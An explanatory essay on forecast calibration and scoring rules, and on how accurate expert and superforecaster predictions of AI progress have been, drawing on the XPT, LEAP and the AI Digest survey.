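# How reliable expert forecasts are when AI developments have no precedent

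## What calibration is and when a forecast leaves the record

Expert forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are probabilities that researchers, analysts and practised forecasters assign to possible developments, such as a system passing a certain examination by a certain year or machines outperforming people at every task. Governments, companies and research funders use these forecasts in planning. Forecasters learn by making predictions, seeing what happens and correcting their mistakes. A weather forecaster gets that feedback every day, but an AI forecaster may wait years for it, and on some of the most consequential questions there has been none. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of artificial general intelligence,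 because it has not arrived. They define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a similar difficulty with forecasting threats to humanity's survival, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

Volcanologists, seismologists and meteorologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from weather forecasting. A forecast may be a single probability or a range, such as a 90% interval, which the forecaster believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting treats the usual 90% interval as two forecasts, one giving a 5% chance that the value falls below the lower end and the other a 5% chance that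 it falls above the upper end.

When data are scarce, analysts often use structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities. One example is Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers. Analysts also turn to superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on questions about politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* specifies that this record covers short time horizons. In 2022, the institute brought superforecasters and subject experts together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where they answered questions about dangers from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

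### Calibration and the scoring of forecasts

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five. To check calibration, an analyst groups past forecasts by stated probability and calculates how often the event happened in each group. A graph of the results is called a calibration curve. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) makes this comparison for 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance was below 20%, rain fell 7% of the time, which is about right. When it was 80% or more, rain fell only half the time. Brier advised forecasters to adjust their scale. Someone whose 90% forecasts have come true half the time can learn to say 50% instead, provided that the events still to be forecast are of the same kind.

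Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore hold that forecasters should aim for sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how strongly a forecast concentrates on particular outcomes.

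Scores combine the two qualities in one number. For questions with a yes-or-no answer, the Brier score is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster stated for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible forecaster scores 1, and anyone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's own version counted the errors for rain and for no rain separately, so it ran from 0 to 2.) The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

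logarithmic score = ln (probability given to the actual outcome)

A higher logarithmic score is better, and the best possible score is 0. The score falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. Both scores are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Because a forecast of zero can earn a score of minus infinity, an analyst may want to put a floor under the logarithmic score. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that with the floor at a probability of one in 1,000, forecasters no longer always get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a one in 2,000 chance can then report zero without scoring worse. Forecasts of unprecedented events often involve probabilities of about that size.

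A skill score compares a forecast with a simple baseline. For the Brier score,

skill score = 1 − (forecast's score / baseline's score)

so that 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline and a negative number is worse. In a worked example of ten rain forecasts, Brier calculated a score of 0.19. Saying 30% every time, which was how often it rained on those occasions, would have scored 0.42. The skill score is therefore 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. Meteorologists adopted skill scores because some places and seasons are harder to predict than others, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that raw scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. With an event that has never happened the baseline is itself in dispute, as nobody knows the frequency to put in it.

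The choice between the Brier and the logarithmic score matters most when something surprising happens. Suppose that one group of forecasters gives an event 2.3%, another gives it 8.6%, and it happens. (The figures are real: according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they are what superforecasters and subject experts in the XPT gave to AI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.)

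| | Group that gave 2.3% | Group that gave 8.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.977² ≈ 0.95 | 0.914² ≈ 0.84 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.023² ≈ 0.0005 | 0.086² ≈ 0.007 |
| Logarithmic score if the event happens | −3.77 | −2.45 |

Both groups had poor and fairly similar Brier scores, but the second group gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the first did. The first group's forecast amounts to odds of about 42 to 1 against and the second's to about 11 to 1, a difference that would have mattered to someone deciding how much to spend on preparation. The gap between their logarithmic scores, 1.32, is the logarithm of 3.7. Over many such questions, the first group, which said 2.3%, would have the better average Brier score if fewer than about one in 18 of the events happened.

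*The problem with the Brier score* gives a starker example. An event happens one time in ten; one forecaster calls it impossible and another gives it 25%. The Brier score ranks the first forecaster higher because 0 is closer to 10% than 25% is. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that for any event with a true probability below one half, a forecast of zero outranks every forecast that is more than double the true probability. If the true probability is one in 1,000, a seismologist who says "never" beats one who says one in 400. Under the logarithmic score, "never" is the worst possible forecast, because a single earthquake brings an infinite penalty. According to the same paper, the Brier score may be suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. That condition fits forecasts of showers better than forecasts of disasters.

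Rare events also distort track records before they happen. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a world in which a large catastrophe such as a pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who correctly says 2% receives a Brier penalty of 0.0004 in every year without a catastrophe. A forecaster who says 0% receives no penalty and has the better record until a catastrophe happens, and there is a 36% chance that none happens in fifty years. When one does happen, the 0% forecaster loses that lead by receiving a penalty of 1.00 against the other's 0.96, but by then it is too late to choose between them.

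### Why a good record supports trust

A good score on past questions is a reason to believe the next answer only if we assume that the old and new questions are what statisticians call exchangeable, an idea that goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) gives the usual definition, that a set of cases is exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. The next case could therefore swap places with any of the old ones without changing that probability. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) explains de Finetti's theorem that a person with exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of yes-or-no events reasons as though tossing a coin of unknown bias, with each toss independent of the others. The old tosses are evidence about the bias, which determines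 the chances on the next toss.

The same reasoning applies to a forecaster's record. If all the past questions to which the forecaster answered 20% are exchangeable with the next question that gets this answer, the share of those past events that happened is a good estimate of the new event's chance. If the next question is of a different kind, we can't rely on that share to estimate its chance.

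Conformal prediction, a machine learning method, gives a measured example of the assumption failing. It puts an interval around each output of any prediction model and guarantees that the intervals will contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The guarantee holds for any data distribution, as long as the old and new data are exchangeable. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that when data drift, the standard intervals contain the true value far less often than 90% of the time over a substantial period. A version of the method adapted to drift stays close to the target, but it has a continuing supply of outcomes to work with, which a forecaster facing a first occurrence lacks.

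Some philosophers doubt that a rational person's beliefs are exchangeable. Wolfgang Schwarz compares a run of coin tosses that strictly alternates between heads and tails with a shuffled version of the same run. Exchangeability requires equal confidence in both, but anyone who saw the strict alternation would suspect a pattern and bet that it would continue. Schwarz concludes that reasonable beliefs mix several hypotheses, including a stable chance, a fixed pattern and a process in which each result depends on the one before. The objection is a good one, especially for a technology that improves from year to year, because the order of the cases is much of the evidence. It leaves forecasters to judge which differences between old and new cases matter, and the scores cannot settle that for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* recalls Nelson Goodman's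 point that the future will trivially resemble the past in some respect but cannot, without contradiction, resemble it in all respects.

A calibration curve therefore doesn't show how reliable a forecaster is on kinds of questions it doesn't include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a definition by Bas van Fraassen in which one person treats another's probabilities as expert *for a given family of propositions*. I may adopt the local weather forecaster's 10% for rain tomorrow without having any reason to adopt their 10% for an earthquake.

 

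A calibration curve can also hide errors on the questions it includes, because it averages over them. Suppose a forecaster gave 100 events a 20% chance each and 20 of them happened, a perfect result. Eighty of the questions were about elections, and 8 of those events happened. The other 20 were about AI, and 12 of those happened. The forecaster should have said 10% for the elections and 60% for AI, but the curve shows neither error.

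Sarma and colleagues make the same distinction between short, well-specified questions, such as whether a system will pass 90% on a named test by 2025, and long, vague ones about human-level intelligence. A forecaster who is well calibrated on the first kind may be poorly calibrated on the second. Sempere suggests one reason, which is plausible but conjectural. Forecasters learn from years of feedback that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a useful assumption for short-range questions, and they may carry it over to long-range questions where it misleads them.

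### Three ways of leaving the record

A forecaster's historical record is the past cases they have learned from and that others can use to score their accuracy. An event can fall outside that record for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes a value falls outside the observed range, as when a river floods higher than at any time since measurements began. In AI, Sarma and colleagues note that GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, when the test appeared in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. The underlying process may be the same as before, in which case the forecaster has to estimate how quickly the probability falls for values beyond the largest one so far.

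Sometimes a familiar process occurs in an unfamiliar place or combination. For example, a storm surge may reach the mouth of a river that is already in flood. Surges and floods each have a long record, but there is no record of the two together. The AI counterpart is a well-known model used for new tasks. Sarma and colleagues cite a field experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range and substantially worse work on tasks outside it. In such cases the forecaster has plenty of relevant data about the parts but has to argue that they will behave the same way together or elsewhere.

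Sometimes the process itself changes. A warming climate alters the odds of extreme heat, so the summers of a century ago are a poor guide to next summer. In AI, the change might come from systems that do AI research themselves. Sarma and colleagues set out the argument that this feedback loop could compress years of progress into months or weeks, and the opposing argument that hardware, data or diminishing returns would hold it back. After such a change, a longer record from before it can mislead forecasters by making them more confident without giving them any relevant evidence.

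It is often hard to tell which of these has happened. A record flood may be a very rare event in the old climate or a fairly common one in a new climate, and one flood is not enough evidence to tell which.

### How little an empty record proves

When something has never happened, it is tempting to conclude that it is very unlikely. The absence is some evidence for that, but in a short record it is weak. Suppose that a disaster has a chance of one in 1,000 each year, independently of other years. The chance that it is missing from a 100-year record is

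0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

or about 90%. The record would have to run for some 690 years before it was more likely than not to include the disaster, and for about 3,000 years before the chance reached 95%. If the yearly chance were one in 10,000, the record would be empty 99% of the time. An empty century therefore does almost nothing to separate a one-in-1,000 danger from a one-in-10,000 danger. It does count against frequent events: at 3% a year, a century without one would be about a 5% coincidence.

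General-purpose language models have a much shorter history, about six years if we count from GPT-3 in 2020. An event with a one-in-ten chance of happening each year would be absent from a six-year record 53% of the time.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for turning such a record into a probability. After n successes in a row, the rule gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance of another. If each year without the event counts as a success, the chance that the event happens next year is what remains:

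1/(n + 2)

After 100 years without the event, the rule gives a probability of 1/102, a little under 1%, which is ten times the true rate in the example above. After six such years, it gives 1/8. The rule's great merit is that it never gives zero, but it treats the years as exchangeable and assumes that every possible frequency of the event was equally likely before any data came in.

Other starting assumptions give other answers. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later developed a family of such rules, with an adjustable number, λ, that sets how much weight the starting assumption gets relative to the evidence. For two possible outcomes and n years without the event, the formula is (λ/2)/(n + λ). Setting λ at 2 gives Laplace's rule. After the same 100 years without the event, setting it at 20 gives a chance of 8.3% for the next year, and setting it at 0.2 gives 0.1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia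 of Philosophy reports the standing complaint that any particular choice of λ is arbitrary. Two experts can therefore use the same 100-year record, make no mistake, and reach probabilities that differ by a factor of about 80.

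## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

In the XPT, 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tournament had 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered subjects including bioweapons, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI.

### The 2022 tournament

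Four of the questions asked how well AI would do on tests that people had designed to be hard for it. Three concerned scores on MMLU, on MATH, which consists of competition problems in mathematics, and on QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long passages of text. The fourth question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better on all four than most participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these probabilities for what actually happened:

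| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but were still surprised by them. But over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Superforecasters were presumably more accurate than the experts on other subjects, which offset their lower accuracy on AI. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely participants' scores were spread), which is small and not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who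 scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

They did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change can never predict an event outside the historical record, so its good score mostly reflects the mix of questions. It would have done much worse on a set with more questions like the four above.

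Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. However, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend. A median helps because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, but it is still too low when nine forecasters out of ten are too low, which is roughly what happened with AI.

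The institute also wanted to know whose views on the distant future deserved more trust, so it compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions about 2024 with the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.15 in either direction to be significant, so the results are evidence against a strong link but do not rule out a weak one.

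### Forecasts made since 2024

By 2025, forecasters had seen three years of rapid progress that the XPT's participants had not. The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June of that year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

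One early question concerned FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics doctoral student several days. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic about AI's progress than most of the panel, and he had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. AI therefore passed the typical forecast for the end of 2026 a year early.

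Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming competitions, were also too low. Todd forecast a best score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters and the public. The best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon were closer. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes four times out of five, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The evaluation organisation METR estimates it from mostly software tasks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey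 opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's median for December. The experts' median would be right only if the longest time horizon grew by just 10% or so more in the remaining seven months, after doubling in less than three weeks. In October Todd thought his own forecast of 6 hours was on track.

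Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd notes that it had reached $100 billion by July. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.) Forecasts of AI use at work came closer. Most forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

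The widest gap between forecast and outcome is in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. Mathematicians solved one of the seven in the next 25 years. Todd gives the researchers' median answer as about 2054. He notes that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the remaining six, on the Navier–Stokes equations. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified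 it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The forecast was wrong by about 28 years, but a median date is not a statement that nothing can happen sooner. Suppose that a researcher thought the breakthrough equally likely in every year until it came. A 50% chance over the 29½ years to mid-2054 then implies a chance of

1 − 0.5^(1.75/29.5) ≈ 0.04

or 4% that it would come within the 21 months to September 2026. A researcher who expected AI to need decades of gradual improvement first would have given less. The same assumption turns the LEAP experts' median of 60% by 2040 into about 7% for the period from mid-2025 to September 2026, although LEAP asked an easier question, whether AI would solve *or substantially assist in solving* one of the problems. The panel disagreed widely about it. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter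 below 30%. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027.

More recent information did not help much. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, so their sharing this miss suggests that the trouble lies in the available evidence as well as in human habits of thought. The inference is weak, however, because the AI forecasters learned largely from what people had written.

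### Where forecasts were close or too high

Around the beginning of 2025, the publication AI Digest invited its readers to forecast AI's progress to the end of the year, and 421 people did. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results. The last column below gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome. That share should be about 80% if respondents were well calibrated.

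| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real software | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
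| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. One other benchmark result was below its forecast, and only the Cybench result was far above its forecast. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the forecast intervals contained the outcome, which is good calibration on some of the subjects that LEAP's panel got wrong.

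The respondents were unusual, however. AI Digest recruited them through its newsletter and X account. Half expected machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. People who expect rapid progress will look skilful in a year when progress is rapid. Epoch AI partly checked for this by comparing respondents who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group forecast the benchmark results slightly better, but the difference was well within chance. The respondents' general outlook therefore doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, though even the second group consisted of people who read an AI newsletter. Many respondents also answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had just raised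 the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%.

The same people forecast AI's effects outside the laboratory less accurately. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecast was a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI counts the first two forecasts as successes, but the average Brier score for the three is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much.

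The XPT's participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, often by a larger margin. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and the median expert expected 600,000, but the actual amount was about 10,000. The same people made the AI and climate forecasts in the same months, so a general habit of expecting too little from new technology does not explain the AI results.

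Experts overestimated how much AI would speed up programmers in a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time taken by 39%, machine learning experts predicted 38% and the developers themselves predicted 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so experience alone would not have corrected their forecasts. METR's follow-up, reported in early 2026, pointed towards a speed-up, so the experts may have been right about the tools available a year later. METR could not put a firm figure on the speed-up because many developers had become unwilling to do some tasks without AI and left those tasks out.

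Forecasts that AI would do little to the wider economy in the short run have held up so far. In March 2025 Todd expected most of the economy to carry on much as usual for a while, and in October 2026 he wrote that he and most other forecasters had been right to expect no large effects on output or employment by then. These forecasts are harder to score than forecasts of benchmark results, because "large" has no agreed meaning. They also concern the effects of using AI, not of building it. But Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of American growth in the first half of 2025, mostly through investment in equipment and software.

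### How much a run of misses proves

Alexander calls AI "a forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere fail, and writes that the best forecasters have underestimated it every year. Some of the experts he spoke to deny there is a problem. Their view is defensible, partly because AI questions share causes. If a new training method makes models better at reasoning, scores rise in mathematics, programming and science together, and revenue may follow.

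The four AI questions in the XPT show how much this matters. If they had been independent, and the superforecasters' probabilities correct, the chance of all four outcomes would have been

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 32,000. Anyone would conclude from this that the probabilities were wrong. Now suppose that a single fact decided all four questions, such as whether larger models would go on improving. The chance of all four could then have been as high as that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about one in 43. That is still an embarrassing result, but it's the kind of thing that happens to good forecasters now and then. For the subject experts the corresponding figures are about one in 500 and one in 12. The truth lies somewhere between the extremes, and nobody knows where.

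Statisticians have a formula for a simple version of the problem. If n questions have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, they are worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8. Adding more hardly helps, because with that correlation even a thousand questions are worth slightly less than two. The same arithmetic applies to the survey for 2025, and there it weakens the favourable evidence. The 684 intervals for the five benchmarks look like a large sample, but they concern only five outcomes in a single year. Had one more model appeared in December, several of the medians might have been too low together.

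A perfectly calibrated forecaster can look badly calibrated when many questions depend on the same thing. For example, a forecaster might see a 20% chance that progress will be fast, in which case ten particular events will all happen, and an 80% chance that it will be slow, in which case none will. The forecaster should then give each event a 20% chance. If progress turns out to be fast, a calibration curve will show that events given a 20% chance happened 100% of the time. To find out whether the 20% was reasonable, we would need many separate years in which progress could have been fast or slow, and AI has had only a few.

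Commentators also choose which forecasts to write about. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, decades before the median researcher expected AI to solve any comparable problem, makes a better story than a RE-Bench score of 1.13 against a forecast of 1.1. Todd partly guards against this selection by grading a list of his own forecasts, including the dull ones. Of five formal forecasts he made for LEAP, three were within his intervals or on course to be, and two were much too low. He also found that the leaders of AI companies had been somewhat too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

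Timing introduces a less obvious bias. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if the event happens. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 50% to each of 100 events, and the 50 that occur are spread evenly over five years. After the first year, ten questions have resolved, all as "yes". The forecaster appears to have given 50% to events that were certain, because the questions that will resolve as "no" stay open for another four years. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures the effect on the forecasting website Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts of 2,018 events. Only 35 of those events had resolved ahead of schedule, but including them raised the share of events that happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points.

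Forecasts that were resolved early make up a much larger share of any list of recent AI surprises. The FrontierMath forecast for 2030, the Millennium Prize forecast for 2040 and the revenue forecast for December 2026 all failed before their dates. Predictions that progress would be *faster* than it has been mostly remain open. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and subject experts 9%. If Bostrom does so in 2028, the superforecasters' error can be counted immediately, but if he does not, their success cannot be counted until 2030. The survey for 2025 avoids this bias because all its questions closed at the end of the year, and it is also the test on which forecasters of AI benchmarks did best. This should make us less confident that experts underestimate AI by as much as the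 most quoted examples suggest.

For comparison, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University collected a far larger set of forecasts, 1,014,122 in all, from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, where people bet on events or compete to predict them. They released the study as a preprint, *The knowability of the future*, and PNAS published it in October 2026. The forecasts cover ten years and twelve fields, with horizons from hours to years. Overall they were very well calibrated. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that this was already true a quarter of the way through a question's life, when much of the relevant information had yet to appear. As questions neared their end, accuracy improved mainly because forecasters became better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

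This is impressive evidence that people can forecast familiar things, but its bearing on AI is limited. The published abstract, quoted with approval in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), mentions systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. According to NEWSru.co.il, the platforms gave too much probability to events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too little to events connected with elections. The error in technology is the opposite of the one made with AI benchmarks. One possible reason is that many questions about technology ask whether a company will launch a product by a certain date, and launches are often late. If so, a forecaster who had responded to the platforms' record by lowering every probability in technology would have become more accurate about launches but less accurate about AI's abilities.

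An error confined to AI would also barely change an average over a million forecasts. If 1% of the events given a 5% chance were AI breakthroughs that actually happen 25% of the time, and the rest happened 5% of the time, events in the whole group would happen 5.2% of the time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) gives a reason to look at smaller groups. Using 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, it found that calibration on Kalshi depends on the field, on how far ahead the event is, and on the combination of the two, so a price of 70 cents can correspond to different chances in different markets.

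None of these objections removes the pattern entirely. The XPT's participants in 2022, LEAP's panel in 2025 and the leading forecasters of 2026 all underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, even though the later groups knew about the earlier surprises. Because forecasters had time to learn between them, these three misses are better evidence of a pattern than ten misses in the same year would be. They suggest that forecasters with mainstream views have been too slow to raise their expectations of what AI can do on tests and problems with checkable answers. They don't justify adding a fixed number of percentage points to every forecast about AI, which would have made the forecasts of the developers' speed-up and of public concern less accurate.

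### Trend errors and events outside the record

Many of the misses can be explained without an unprecedented event. Some forecasters started from an outdated number. The survey for 2025 gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' combined annualised revenue, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure given. Applying the same multiple to the December figure would have produced a forecast of almost $22 billion and removed about half of the error in proportional terms. The other half came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year and many respondents had assumed that it would double or triple. LEAP had a similar problem when it told its panel that AI assisted with 2% of working hours. A later version of the source put the figure at about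 4%.

Other forecasters had the right data but didn't extrapolate from it. Epoch AI read the reasons respondents gave for their low forecasts on Cybench. Some had ignored the trend on earlier benchmarks and relied on a general impression that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Both are ordinary mistakes that forecasters can learn from.

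A subtler mistake is to expect steady progress to add the same number of percentage points at each step. Todd writes that he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose that the odds of solving a problem double at regular intervals. A score that starts at 2% then goes to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72% and 84%. The first three doublings add 12 percentage points and the next three add 43, although the odds double at the same rate throughout. Someone who extends a straight line from the early scores will forecast far too low, and will probably describe the later gains as a sudden leap.

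On FrontierMath, the accuracy of a forecast that extended the past trend depended on the starting point. The record score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which means the odds of solving a problem doubled about five times in a year. Nine more months at that rate would have given about 90% in September 2026, close to the actual score of 94%. But if the forecaster started from the 24% that o3 had reached in December 2024, the odds had doubled only about once, and the same method gives 55%. Both forecasts apply the method correctly. They differ because the data covered only about a year and included one large jump, so the forecaster had to decide whether such jumps were part of the trend.

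Todd faced the same decision over the general pace of progress. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last. Many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old rate and the new one, and they were too low because the new rate continued. Choosing the middle was defensible, since the data could not show which rate would hold. It is hard to call this a simple mistake in reading the trend, because the faster rate may have come from a change in how AI was developed, such as new methods of training models to reason, which made the older data less relevant.

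The mathematical breakthroughs departed more clearly from past results. Forecasters had years of scores on problems with known answers, and they had to judge whether a system that solved those would also find ideas that no mathematician had found. Todd thought there might be a large gap between these two abilities, which was reasonable, but there were no past cases to test it against. People solve famous problems so seldom that the historical record gave no reason to expect quick progress. Forecasters who underestimated the danger of biological and chemical threats had a comparable difficulty. Many rightly doubted that a model would help an expert develop a truly new threat, but they failed to foresee that it could meaningfully help people with only basic training.

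The developers in METR's study, and the experts who predicted how much AI would speed up their work, also extrapolated from one setting to another. AI did well on self-contained programming tasks, and they expected it to do well on large projects with experienced maintainers. They were too optimistic, whereas forecasters of AI progress in mathematics were too pessimistic, so guesses about how far an ability will carry over can be wrong in either direction.

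Forecasters can use new data to correct errors about scale and pace sooner than errors about developments with no precedent. Todd reports that he had corrected his mistakes about scale and pace by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. No AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem before September 2026, so until then nobody could correct forecasts about those problems in the same way.

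## How volcanologists forecast familiar and unfamiliar eruptions

Some volcanoes erupt so often that the scientists who monitor them can learn from their forecasting mistakes, which forecasters of AI's mathematical breakthroughs had no chance to do. Occasionally one of these volcanoes does something nobody at its observatory has seen before. Volcanologists have used the same procedure to forecast both familiar and unfamiliar events, which allows a comparison that is hard to make in AI.

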